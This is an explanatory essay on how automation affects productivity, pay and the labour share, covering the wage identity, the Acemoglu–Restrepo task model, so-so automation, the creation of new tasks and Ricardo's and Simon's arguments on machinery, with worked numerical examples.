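# Automation, productivity and pay: why gains may bypass workers, and what earlier mechanisation shows

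## How productivity, pay and the labour share are connected

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before. Nineteenth-century mill owners used power looms to weave cloth that people had woven by hand, and companies now use AI models to write code and answer customers' questions. The remaining workers usually produce more per hour. Economists measure this as labour productivity, which is inflation-adjusted output per worker or per hour worked. Rising labour productivity has made workers in industrial countries many times richer over the long run, but their gains have been less consistent over shorter periods. British output per worker grew much faster than real wages in the decades up to about 1840, a period the economic historian Robert Allen called Engels' pause. Economists now disagree about whether AI will bring a similar period.

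People who argue about whether "workers gained" often use different definitions. Two people can agree on every figure and still disagree because one means the average worker and the other the typical one, or because they used different price indexes to adjust for inflation. The accounting that separates these differences requires only multiplication and division.

### Who gets the output

A firm's value added is its sales minus what it spends on materials and services from other firms. The total value added of all firms is the output of the business economy. Leaving taxes aside, all of this output is somebody's income. One part is compensation, which includes wages and salaries, benefits such as pensions and health insurance, and the employer's social contributions. The rest is capital income, which covers profits, interest, rent and the money that replaces worn-out equipment. The labour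 share is compensation divided by value added.

In the United States, the labour share for businesses outside farming was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026) from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

The level of the labour share depends partly on convention. A plumber who owns a van earns a single income, and nobody can observe how much of it is a return on the van. BLS's *Estimating the US labor share* explains that the agency assumes the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. In 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this assumption put their labour income above their total income, which implies that their capital income was negative. The share also depends on whether depreciation is subtracted from output. BLS prefers output before depreciation for judging whether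 pay tracks productivity, and output after depreciation for judging how far workers share in what an economy can consume.

### The wage identity

Write *W* for total compensation in money, *L* for the number of workers, *Y* for the quantity of output and *P* for its price. The average money wage is *W/L*. Divide it by *P* and the result is the average product wage: pay in terms of the things that workers produce. Multiplying and dividing by *Y* gives

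*(W/L) / P = (W / PY) × (Y/L)*

or, in words, average product wage = labour share × output per worker. For small changes, wage growth therefore equals productivity growth plus the growth of the share. For large changes the two have to be multiplied.

Suppose output per worker is worth £100,000 a year and the labour share is 60 percent, so average pay is £60,000. New machines then raise output per worker by 20 percent, to £120,000 at unchanged prices. The effect on average pay depends on the labour share afterwards.

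| Labour share afterwards | Average pay | Change in pay | Capital income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £72,000 | +20% | £48,000 |
| 54% | £64,800 | +8% | £55,200 |
| 50% | £60,000 | 0 | £60,000 |
| 45% | £54,000 | −10% | £66,000 |

If output per worker rises by 20 percent while the labour share falls from 60 to 54 percent, average pay rises by 8 percent. The share has fallen by six percentage points, or a tenth, and 1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08. If the share fell to 50 percent, pay would stay the same, because 60 divided by 1.2 is 50. If it fell further, workers would earn less than they did before automation.

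"Pay lags productivity", "pay stagnates" and "pay falls" are separate claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before it. Any fall in the labour share shows that average product wages lagged productivity. Those wages fall only if the labour share drops by more than enough to offset productivity growth, and after a 20 percent productivity gain that takes a very large drop. Commentators often infer falling wages from a falling labour share without checking whether the drop was large enough.

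The identity is true by definition, so it cannot show what caused a change in pay or the labour share. Either a union's defeat or a new machine could lower the share from 60 to 54 percent, and the arithmetic would be the same in both cases.

### Whose prices

Workers' consumption wage is their pay divided by the prices of what they buy, and it can move quite differently from the product wage. If new looms cut the price of cloth by 30 percent while weavers' money wage falls by 10 percent, their product wage, measured in cloth, rises by about 29 percent. If cloth makes up a tenth of household spending and other prices don't change, the cost of living falls by 3 percent and the weavers' consumption wage falls by about 7 percent. Labour has become more expensive for the employer relative to the price of cloth, even though the weavers can buy less with their pay.

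Everyone else who buys cloth is about 3 percent better off on an unchanged money wage. A productivity gain can reach workers who don't use the machine in this way, but only if competition is strong enough to push the price down. Otherwise the mill owner keeps the saving as profit. Workers must also buy the product, so cheaper machine tools do little directly for a household budget.

In American data, the choice of price index has mattered as much as the labour share to the gap between pay growth and productivity growth. BLS's *Changes in the compensation–productivity gap, the labor share, and the price deflator* splits the gap between growth in hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, and growth in productivity into a part due to the labour share and a part due to differences between price indexes. The figures here are percentage points a year for businesses outside farming. The sum of the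 two parts differs from the published gap by 0.03 points in 1973–1990 and by 0.01 points in each of the other periods.

| Period | Pay growth minus productivity growth | Due to the labour share | Due to price indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | −0.23 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| 1973–1990 | −0.63 | −0.09 | −0.57 |
| 1990–2000 | −0.68 | +0.08 | −0.77 |
| 2000–2015 | −1.13 | −0.63 | −0.49 |

In the 1990s, pay grew two thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than productivity, even though the labour share rose slightly. The gap arose because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what businesses produced, not because owners gained at workers' expense. Over the following fifteen years, roughly half of the gap did reflect gains by owners at workers' expense.

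Output prices can also rise faster than consumer prices. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, BLS recorded a 2.2 percent rise in productivity and a 3.7 percent rise in hourly compensation. Output prices rose 5.0 percent, so the product wage fell by about 1.2 percent. Consumer prices rose less, so the consumption wage fell by only 0.1 percent.

### Which workers

The identity concerns average pay, which a few very high earners can pull up. Median pay, which is what the worker in the middle of the ranking earns, is closer to what most people mean by a typical wage. As econjared points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the labour share could even rise because the best-paid did well while low earners fell behind.

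In VoxEU's *Link between US pay and productivity*, Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers find that median pay in the United States began to fall behind average pay around 1973, but average pay began to fall behind productivity only around 2000. An OECD working paper, *Decoupling of wages from productivity* (2017), reports that over two decades the labour share fell in about two thirds of the countries it covers, and the ratio of median to average wages fell in all but two. It attributes the falling ratio more to very fast wage growth at the top than to stagnation in the middle.

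The best-known chart of the subject comes from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning think tank in Washington. EPI's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) compares productivity, after depreciation, with the average compensation of production and non-supervisory workers, who make up roughly 80 percent of the private workforce. EPI adjusts their pay for inflation, and both series start at 100 in early 1948. By early 1957 each stood at about 136. Afterwards the series contains an example of every claim in the wage debate:

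- Between the last quarters of 1978 and 1990, productivity rose 6 percent and pay fell 6 percent.
- In the first quarter of 1995 pay was exactly where it had been in the third quarter of 1982, although productivity had risen 19 percent.
- From then until the end of 2019 pay grew 28 percent and productivity 47 percent.

The first two periods overlap, so a writer can describe pay in much of the 1980s as either falling or flat, depending on the starting year.

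EPI attributes the divergence to policy, but its chart alone cannot establish that, or that typical workers receive less than they contribute. The economist Matt Rognlie, quoted in the blog post *Pay/productivity gap graphs are nonsense*, objects that comparing typical pay with average productivity assumes that the typical worker's own productivity rose as fast as the average, which it may not have. His objection does not dispute the rise in inequality, but it means the word "gap" may mislead by suggesting that typical workers' pay fell behind their own productivity.

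Stansbury and Summers (2017), in *Productivity and Pay*, tested whether technology causes pay and productivity to diverge. If it does, they reasoned, the two should diverge faster when productivity grows faster. They found no substantial evidence that productivity growth moves together with either the labour share or the ratio of mean to median pay. This is evidence against simple technological explanations, but it is weaker evidence against explanations based on machines that replace workers while saving little money, because those machines would lower the labour share without raising measured productivity much.

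Average hourly pay also leaves out anyone who has lost a job. If a workshop of 100 equally paid people installs machines, keeps 50 workers and raises their pay by 10 percent, the average wage rises 10 percent but the total wage bill falls 45 percent. The average can also rise without anyone getting a raise, if low-paid workers lose their jobs. EPI's pay index jumped by 5 percent in the second quarter of 2020, when pandemic closures put large numbers of low-paid people out of work.

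### What moves the share

To predict the labour share, economists need a theory of how employers set wages. Most begin with the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker. Suppose four bakers make 400 loaves a day and a fifth brings the total to 470. The fifth baker's marginal product is 70 loaves, and a bakery that has to compete for interchangeable bakers will pay each of them about the value of 70 loaves. The five bakers make an average of 94 loaves each, so the labour share is about 70/94, or 74 percent.

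Now suppose a new machine lets five bakers make 600 loaves, but the fifth baker adds only 50 of them because the machine does most of the work an extra baker used to do. Output per worker rises from 94 to 120 loaves, while the competitive wage falls from 70 to 50. Productivity and pay can diverge like this because productivity statistics measure average output per worker, whereas pay in this theory depends on how much the last worker hired adds.

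The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital replaces labour when their relative price changes. Suppose wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5, and a labour share of 60 percent rises to about 61 percent because relative wages rose by more than machines per worker. If firms use 15 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 1.5 and the share falls to about 59 percent. If the elasticity is exactly one, the share does not change. Capital and labour are complements when the elasticity is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

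The standard textbook model has one kind of labour, one kind of capital and constant returns to scale. In this model, more capital always raises the marginal product of labour, so wages do not fall even if the elasticity is high. The elasticity determines only how the larger output is divided between capital and labour. Pay can fall only if something else changes, as happened in the bakery when the machine took over part of the bakers' work.

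Some workers also earn a rent, which is pay above what they could get in their next best job. If a print worker earns £25 an hour because of a strong union but could get £18 elsewhere, the rent is £7. If a machine takes over the job, the worker loses that £7 an hour even if work at £18 is plentiful, and the loss would not appear in unemployment figures.

### The belief in constant shares

For much of the twentieth century, economists believed that the labour share did not change in the long run, so they thought they could ignore most of these connections. The classical economists had not assumed a constant share. David Ricardo called the laws that govern the division of output the principal problem of political economy, and he expected the proportions to differ from one stage of society to another. The later view goes back to the British statistician Arthur Bowley, who concluded in 1937 that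 the division of British income had not changed in any important way between 1880 and 1913, or between 1913 and 1924. John Maynard Keynes called the result "a bit of a miracle" but counted it among the best-established facts in economic statistics. Paul Samuelson's textbook later named it Bowley's Law.

Keynes's evidence for a stable labour share was thin. Krämer (2010), in *The alleged stability of the labour share of income in macroeconomic theories*, traces his figures to tables that the economist Michał Kalecki had assembled from several incompatible sources. The tables covered manual workers' wages but not salaries. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounting, estimated that national income figures for the years between the wars could be off by as much as 20 percent. Kalecki's British share stays between 40.7 and 43.7 percent, but his American share climbs from 34.9 percent in 1919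 to 39.3 percent in 1923. With output and the number of manual workers held fixed, that rise would mean 13 percent more pay. Krämer notes that there is no agreed threshold for calling such a series stable.

The idea became part of growth theory all the same. In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor wrote of "remarkable historical constancies" that a satisfactory model must account for (quoted in Smith 2019), and in 1961 he drew up a list. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) restate it in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*: output per worker and capital per worker grow at rates without a trend, and the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output and capital's share of income also have no trend. Economists then chose models that reproduced these patterns. A production function with an elasticity of substitution of one is a convenient way to do this, and it keeps the labour share fixed however much capital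 accumulates.

If the labour share is constant, the wage identity implies that average product wages grow exactly as fast as productivity. Workers then seem certain to get their proportion of the gains from machinery, and the only remaining question is how to make productivity grow faster. Krämer suggests that this is one reason why macroeconomists largely stopped working on the division of income. The assumption was also politically useful, because it implied that unions pressing for a larger share were fighting a law of economics. But a model that assumes a constant share cannot predict a fall, and even if the share returns to its old level after fifty years, pay could lag behind productivity for a whole working lifetime. Most of Kaldor's stylised facts about growth have held up in post-war British and American data, but *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* finds that the American labour share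 has fallen since 1990.

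## The task model: how automation can raise output and lower pay

In the textbook model, new technology only makes capital or labour more productive, so the model cannot represent a machine that takes over part of people's work, as in the bakery. To include this, economists divide production into tasks, each done by people or machines. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) traces this approach to a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which the economy grows as innovations move product lines from labour to capital. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses a later version in which inventors can also create new tasks for people. In that version, automation always lowers an industry's labour share, but whether it lowers pay depends on how much money it saves.

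### Tasks on a line

Making a shirt involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, bookkeeping, marketing and transport. Acemoglu and Restrepo arrange such tasks on a line from *N* − 1 to *N*, which always has a length of one. The tasks where people have the greatest advantage over machines are at the top. Firms can use machines for any task below a point *I* on the line, while every task above it needs a person.

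Automation raises *I*. New tasks raise *N*, which adds work at the top of the line and drops an equal length of obsolete, mechanised work from the bottom. If *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.4, people do 60 percent of the tasks. Automating another tenth of the tasks raises *I* to 0.5 and lowers people's share to 50 percent. Adding the same length of new tasks instead shifts the line to run from 0.1 to 1.1 and raises people's share to 70 percent.

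The model assumes that machines are cheaper than people for every task below *I* and that new tasks are profitable from the start, so firms adopt both kinds of invention at once. Output is then

*Y* = Π × ( Γ^(1/σ) × (*aL*)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Γ)^(1/σ) × (*bK*)^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

- *L* and *K* are the amounts of labour and capital.
- Γ is the task content of production: the fraction of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at their respective tasks. If σ is one, Γ is simply *N* − *I*.
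- σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. In this model it is also the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.
- *a* and *b* are the general productivity of labour and of capital. A rise in *a* makes people better at everything they do.
- Π is a further productivity term, which captures the gain from giving tasks to whichever of the two is cheaper.

With a constant Γ, this would be a standard production function. The difference is that automation lowers Γ and new tasks raise it.

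Now let *w* be the wage of one worker and *r* the cost of hiring one unit of capital. The labour share is

*s* = 1 / (1 + *q*), where *q* = ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × ((*r*/*b*) / (*w*/*a*))^(1−σ)

and *q* is capital income divided by labour income. The first part of *q* depends on who does which tasks, and the second on what labour and capital cost once their productivity is taken into account. Suppose Γ is 0.6, σ is 0.8 and the two adjusted costs are equal, which gives a labour share of 60 percent. If labour then becomes twice as expensive relative to capital, the share rises only to about 63 percent. If machines take over another tenth of the tasks at unchanged costs, it falls to 50 percent.

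Automation also changes *w* and *r*, so this formula alone does not show that the share must fall. But *q* can also be written in terms of quantities, as ((1 − Γ)/Γ)^(1/σ) × (*bK*/*aL*)^((σ−1)/σ). If the amounts of capital and labour stay the same, automation changes only Γ in this expression. A rise in *I* lowers Γ, which raises *q* and lowers the labour share, whatever the elasticity. A rise in *N* does the opposite.

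### Better tools are different

Some inventions make people or machines more productive at all the tasks they already do. These change *a* or *b* but not Γ, and *Modeling Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) shows that their effects are much milder. With a capital share of 40 percent and an elasticity of 0.7, making all machines 10 percent more productive raises output by about 4 percent and the wage by 5.7 percent. Making all workers 10 percent more productive raises output by about 6 percent and the wage by 4.3 percent. In either case, the labour share changes by less than 2 percent of its level.

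In this setting, improvements in capital always raise the wage, while improvements in labour lower it only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is smaller than the capital share. Most estimates of that elasticity lie between 0.5 and 1, well above a capital share of 30 to 40 percent. Economists who treat automation as an improvement in capital or labour have therefore almost ruled out a fall in wages before looking at any data.

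The same machine can belong in either category, depending on what it replaces. When a mill owner replaces an old power loom with a faster one, no weaver loses a task, and demand for labour in the remaining tasks rises. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the deepening of automation. When the owner replaces a hand weaver with the same loom, *I* rises because the machine takes over a task that a person did.

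A technology that "augments" workers, as companies often say their products do, is not necessarily good for them. A better drill, for example, makes people more productive only at drilling. If customers want little more drilling when it becomes cheaper, firms need fewer hours of it, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that the real wages of the workers who do it can fall.

### Displacement against productivity

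An industry's wage bill is its value added multiplied by its labour share. Automation raises value added, and firms then want more labour for the tasks that machines cannot do (the productivity effect). It also lowers the labour share, because machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect). The wage bill grows only if the productivity effect is larger. How a change in the wage bill divides between jobs and pay depends on the labour market, which the model does not specify. If the number of workers is fixed, only pay changes.

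Automation in this model raises productivity by letting a firm replace an expensive way of doing a task with a cheaper one, not by making anyone better at the task. The size of the productivity effect therefore depends on the cost saved. If σ is one, output rises by the fraction of tasks automated multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of labour's cost to the machine's.

Suppose clerks answer enquiries at a cost of £10 each, and a company introduces software that answers them just as well. Suppose also that the labour share is 60 percent, enquiries make up one percent of all tasks, and the supplies of labour and capital are fixed. Automation lowers the labour share to 59 percent, a relative fall of 1.7 percent, whatever the software costs.

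| Cost of an enquiry with software | Output | Labour share | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9 | +0.1% | −1.7% | −1.6% |
| £5 | +0.7% | −1.7% | −1.0% |
| £1 | +2.3% | −1.7% | +0.6% |

The company adopts the software in all three cases because it saves money each time. But the average wage rises only if the software costs less than about £1.90 an enquiry. At £9, the clerks lose their tasks and workers gain almost nothing from higher output. This is so-so automation, which is good enough for firms to adopt but not much cheaper than the people it replaces. Brilliant machines, which public debate tends to focus on, are the most likely to raise pay in this model.

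Acemoglu and Restrepo cited automated customer service as an example of so-so automation, because people generally considered it poor. They wrote before companies began using large language models for it, so the example may be out of date. Whether a technology is so-so depends on its cost and quality, and both can change within a few years.

The effect on workers also depends on their wage. A machine that costs £9 saves £1 if it replaces a £10 worker and £31 if it replaces a £40 worker, so automation does most harm where labour is already cheap and plentiful. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this might explain why robots appear to have had better effects on workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where middle-aged production workers are becoming scarce, than in the United States.

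New tasks also raise output, but they give people a larger share of the work. The resulting rise in demand for labour is called the reinstatement effect. Because output and the labour share both rise, new tasks always increase the wage bill.

The national labour share also depends on the mix of industries. It is an average of the industries' labour shares, weighted by value added, so it changes when activity moves between industries even if no industry's own share does. This composition effect can be large enough to offset a steep fall in one industry's share. In the United States, the labour share in agriculture fell from 33 percent around 1850 to 17 percent around 1870 as farmers bought horse-powered reapers and harvesters. Agriculture made up about a third of the economy, so this alone would have lowered the national share by more than five percentage points. But activity was also moving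 into industry, where the labour share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. Assuming a labour share of 50 percent in industry, moving about a sixth of national output there from farming would have offset the fall.

Acemoglu and Restrepo read the rise in industry's own labour share as a sign of new tasks, such as factory jobs making farm equipment and, later, clerical work. That is a reasonable inference, but other things can also raise the labour share. The composition effect could equally have gone the other way. If workers leave a mechanised industry for one that pays out less of its value added in wages, the national labour share falls further.

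### A worked example

The simplest version of the model shows how the same kind of invention can first raise pay and then lower it. Let σ be one, and let one unit of capital do as much of any task as one worker. Each worker has *k* = 10 units of capital, and this amount never changes. The labour share *s* is then the fraction of tasks that people do. The capital is spread over the remaining fraction, 1 − *s*, so each mechanised task gets *k*/(1 − *s*) units per worker in the economy. Output per worker is

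*y* = (*k*/(1 − *s*))^(1−*s*) × (1/*s*)^*s*

and the wage is the labour share of that, which simplifies to

*w* = *s* × *y* = (*s* × *k*/(1 − *s*))^(1−*s*)

| Labour share | Output per worker | Wage | Capital income per worker | Cost of a worker relative to a unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.92 | 2.95 | 1.97 | 15 |
| 50% | 6.32 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 30% | 9.23 | 2.77 | 6.46 | 4.3 |

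As the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent, output rises by 28 percent and the wage by 7 percent. As it falls further to 30 percent, output rises by another 46 percent but the wage falls by 12 percent. Over the whole process, output per worker nearly doubles and the wage falls by 6 percent.

At first, a worker costs 15 times as much as a machine that can do the same task, so automating the task saves a lot of money. But as more tasks are automated, the economy has to spread the same ten units of capital over all of them. Capital becomes scarcer and its hire price more than triples, until a worker costs only 4.3 times as much as a machine. Each new round of automation therefore saves less than the one before.

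Meanwhile, displacement gets worse as people are left with fewer tasks. Losing one percent of all tasks takes away a sixtieth of people's work when they do 60 percent of the total, but a thirtieth when they do 30 percent. Displaced workers have to crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers what an additional worker adds there.

The wage peaks at 3.18, when the labour share is about 46 percent and the two effects are equal. In the extreme case, the labour share falls to 9 percent. A worker then costs the same as a unit of capital, so firms have no reason to automate further. Output per worker is 11, but the wage is 1, the same amount a worker would produce without machines.

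When each worker has more capital, automation can go further before it lowers wages. The wage peaks at a labour share of about 55 percent if each worker has five units of capital, and about 39 percent with twenty. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove more generally that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximises the wage depends only on capital per worker.

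They also estimate that the labour share is above this level in all twelve industrial countries they study, and that more automation would therefore raise average wages. In the United States, they attribute about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. These estimates are less convincing than the proof because they rely on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which depends on the unit of measurement. If they counted capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the logarithm would be negative for the United States and the conclusion could reverse.

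In *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo set the elasticity to 0.7 and assume that people and machines are equally productive at every task. Under these assumptions, automation lowers the wage whenever the capital stock is worth between 2 and 6.5 years of output, and the American figure is about 3. Ordinary values can therefore produce a fall in wages, but the result depends on how productive people and machines are across all tasks, which nobody has measured.

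The labour share in the worked example is now 30 percent. If new tasks raise *N* from 1 to 1.2 while *I* stays at 0.7, people again do half of all tasks. If a worker did only as much in a new task as a unit of capital did in the old one, the wage would return to 3.16, but output would fall back to 6.32. No firm would introduce such tasks, because a worker costs at least 4.3 times as much as a unit of capital.

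Workers therefore have to be far more productive in the new tasks than machines were in the obsolete ones. When the labour share reaches 50 percent, a worker costs ten times as much as a unit of capital, so all of the new tasks are profitable only if workers' productivity advantage is more than ten to one. With an advantage of twelve to one, output per worker rises from 9.23 to 10.40 and the wage from 2.77 to 5.20. Output grows by only 13 percent, so most of the recovery in pay comes from the higher labour share.

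### Competition, skills and the supply of capital

The worked example holds capital fixed even though its hire price more than triples. In practice, investors would respond by building more machines. With twenty units of capital per worker instead of ten, the wage at a labour share of 30 percent would be 4.50 instead of 2.77. The fall in pay is therefore best read as a short-run result, and its duration depends on how quickly capital accumulates.

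The model also assumes competitive markets. It can allow for a union that bargains for higher pay, as long as firms then choose how many people to employ at that wage. It cannot easily allow for a change in employers' power over workers, or in firms' power to charge more than their costs. Either change could lower the labour share without any automation. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that wages would then fall directly, without the gain in output that automation brings.

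Even the claim that automation raises output depends on competition. The print worker in the earlier example earns £25 an hour but could get only £18 elsewhere. If a machine can do the job for £20 an hour, the employer saves £5 by installing it, but the worker loses £7, so together they are £2 an hour worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in a research brief for MIT, conclude that firms tend to automate too much when wages exceed what workers could earn elsewhere, because firms look at the wage and ignore the worker's next best job.

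The model also assumes that there is only one kind of worker, so everybody earns the same wage. With several kinds, displaced workers compete for the tasks of others, which also lowers the wages of people whose own work no machine can do. Acemoglu and colleagues compare 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, race and birthplace, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12 percent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2 percent. When a group gained 10 percent more new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5 percent.

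These estimates fit the theory, but they cannot show whether automation lowered the displaced groups' real pay. They compare groups of workers, so they leave out the productivity effect, which is any benefit that reaches all workers, such as cheaper goods.

### Where new tasks come from

Without new tasks, continued automation would push people into an ever smaller part of production. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that profit incentives counteract this. Automation raises output per worker by more than it raises wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to what it produces. Inventors then have more reason to develop products and services that use people, and less reason to replace them. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's growth model, this feedback can keep automation and the creation of new tasks at the same pace, with a stable labour share.

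In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, if automation outpaces new tasks only because several inventions happened to arrive together, the labour share eventually returns to its old level. If automation has become permanently easier to invent than new tasks, the share settles at a lower level. If capital is cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, firms end up automating every task. They write that "there is no necessity" that new tasks keep pace. By their accounting, new tasks roughly offset displacement in the United States between 1947 and 1987 but not in the following thirty years.

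The best direct evidence on new tasks comes from Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*. They compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of about 30,000 occupational titles, which the Bureau uses to classify people's descriptions of their jobs, and recorded when new titles appeared. "Technician, fingernail" entered in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. They then compared the text of all American utility patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as augmenting an occupation if it resembled what the occupation produces, and as automating it if it resembled the tasks its workers perform.

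Most current employment is in specialities that appeared after 1940. New job titles appeared in occupations where augmenting patents were common, but automating patents did not predict them, even though the same occupations tended to receive both kinds. The result held when the researchers used only the variation in patenting that came from breakthrough inventions two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that growing occupations were simply attracting patents. New work also depended on demand. It appeared more slowly in occupations hit by competition from Chinese imports and faster in those favoured by demographic changes.

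This counts against the idea that automating an occupation by itself creates new work for the same people. It is weaker evidence against the feedback in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, which works through economy-wide wages. If automation lowers clerks' wages and an entrepreneur in another industry invents a job for them, a comparison between occupations would miss the connection. But the finding on Chinese imports is a problem for any theory in which weak demand for labour leads to new work, because less new work emerged in the occupations where those imports weakened demand.

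New work often goes to different people from those who lost their old jobs. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises a 2026 paper by the same researchers, who find that 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. Workers under 30 and those with more education were the most likely to hold these jobs, and people aged 55 to 64 were the least likely. New work paid more than existing work for similar people, but the premium shrank as more workers acquired the skills. This suggests that employers often create new work to obtain scarce expertise, whereas the feedback argument relies on labour being cheap.

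Public spending can also create new work. In 1950, the share of employment in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties where the US government had commissioned large manufacturing plants during the Second World War than in similar counties. There had been no difference in 1940. The effect is small, but it indicates that new tasks can appear without wages falling first.

A more basic objection is that people may not be better than machines at the new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that they are. The economist Wassily Leontief feared that machines would displace workers as they had displaced horses, and Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that horses, unlike people, had no advantage in the new and more complex tasks that replaced their old ones. Susskind (2017), in *A Model of Technological Unemployment*, doubts that people will keep this advantage. He points out that economists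 had described driving, taking restaurant orders and identifying a bird from a glimpse as hard to automate, and that some form of each was automated within about two years.

Susskind's model has two kinds of capital. One makes the remaining tasks more valuable, as in the optimistic account, while the other can do those tasks in place of people. As the second kind accumulates, people specialise in a shrinking set of tasks and wages fall towards zero. This result depends on a fixed range of goods, which rules out new kinds of work. But new tasks would help only if people did them more cheaply than machines, and people would lose that advantage if AI systems learned new work as quickly as they did.

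## Capital supply, bargaining and market power: further theories of who gains

The basic task model takes the amount of capital as given and assumes that neither firms nor workers have any power over prices or pay. Other theories each drop one of these assumptions, and some reach the opposite conclusion about wages. The oldest dates from 1821 and concerns employers who buy a machine with money they would otherwise have spent on wages.

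### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo at first believed that machinery benefited everyone. If new machines let stocking makers produce four times as many stockings, but customers wanted only twice as many, some workers would lose their jobs. Ricardo reasoned that the capital that had paid them would still exist, so its owners would use it to employ them to make something else. Wages would stay the same and goods would be cheaper.

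Ricardo withdrew this view, as far as workers were concerned, in 1821, when his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* reached its third edition. In a new chapter, "On Machinery", he describes a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools. The other £13,000 is a stock of food and other necessities, which pays the year's wages. The workers produce £15,000 of necessities a year. The capitalist consumes £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 left for next year's wages.

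One year, the capitalist has half the workers build a machine instead.

| | Before | Year of building | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

The capitalist is no poorer, because the machine is worth the £7,500 of necessities that the workers did not produce. But the fund for wages has fallen by 58 percent. Ricardo had assumed that whenever the income of capitalists and landlords grew, total output would grow too. He now saw that employers base their decisions on profit, while the number of workers they can support depends on total output. He concluded that workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

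Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He expected cheaper goods to help capitalists save more, and the new savings to employ more people. He also thought inventions usually arrive gradually and are funded from new savings rather than money already set aside for wages. He argued that if a country rejected machines, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home.

Other economists disputed the example almost at once. McCulloch wrote in 1830 that better machinery does not tend to reduce the demand for labour and usually increases it. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell later objected that Ricardo had left out the effect of unemployment on wages. If redundant workers accept lower pay, other employers can profitably hire them, so total output need not fall even though wages do.

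Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, work out the further assumptions that Ricardo's figures require. In their reconstruction, buildings and tools last forever, the economy does not grow, and the machine works only on the better land. The worst land in use determines the rate of profit, so any extra output from the machine goes to landlords as rent. Total employment can recover if landlords spend that rent on handmade goods, but only if the extra rent is worth about half of the original harvest. Freni and Salvadori add that requiring strong assumptions does not make such cases rare, because the assumptions serve mainly to isolate the effect.

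### When capital is plentiful

In Ricardo's account, workers suffer because the machine uses up capital that would have paid their wages. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, assume instead that investors supply as much capital as firms want at a constant interest rate. They also assume perfect competition and constant returns to scale, so that doubling all inputs doubles output. Under these conditions, they prove that new technology raises the average real wage as long as investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show investment goods becoming relatively cheaper.

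Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the argument to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, who gave a simpler version. Suppose each unit of output sells for 1 and requires *a* hours of labour and *b* units of capital, which production uses up. With a wage *w* and an interest rate *r*, competition brings costs into line with the price:

*w* × *a* + (1 + *r*) × *b* = 1

Suppose a unit of output takes 0.5 hours of labour (*a*) and 0.4 units of capital (*b*), and the interest rate is 10 percent, so the wage is 1.12. A new method needs 0.3 hours of labour and 0.58 units of capital. At the old wage, output made this way costs 0.97 per unit and sells for 1, so firms that use the method make extra profit and compete for workers to expand. Because the interest rate is fixed, the wage has to rise to 1.21 before costs equal the price again. Pay rises by 8 percent, even though the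 labour share falls from 56 to 36 percent.

The same reasoning changes the result of the worked example from the task model. In that example, each worker had ten units of capital, and each unit earned 0.197 when people did 60 percent of the tasks. If investors add capital until the return falls back to 0.197, automation raises the wage at every stage.

| Labour share | Wage with capital fixed at 10 | Return with capital fixed | Wage with return fixed at 0.197 | Capital per worker this requires |
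|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.95 | 0.197 | 2.95 | 10 |
| 50% | 3.16 | 0.316 | 5.08 | 26 |
| 30% | 2.77 | 0.646 | 44 | 525 |

When the labour share falls to 50 percent, the wage rises by 72 percent instead of 7 percent. But this takes about 16 more units of capital per worker. If a unit of capital costs as much as a unit of output, that is more than three years of the economy's original output. The case in the last row requires over fifty times the original capital, so we can learn little from the long-run result about wages during the transition. Caselli and Manning compare the starting point with the end point and do not model the years between.

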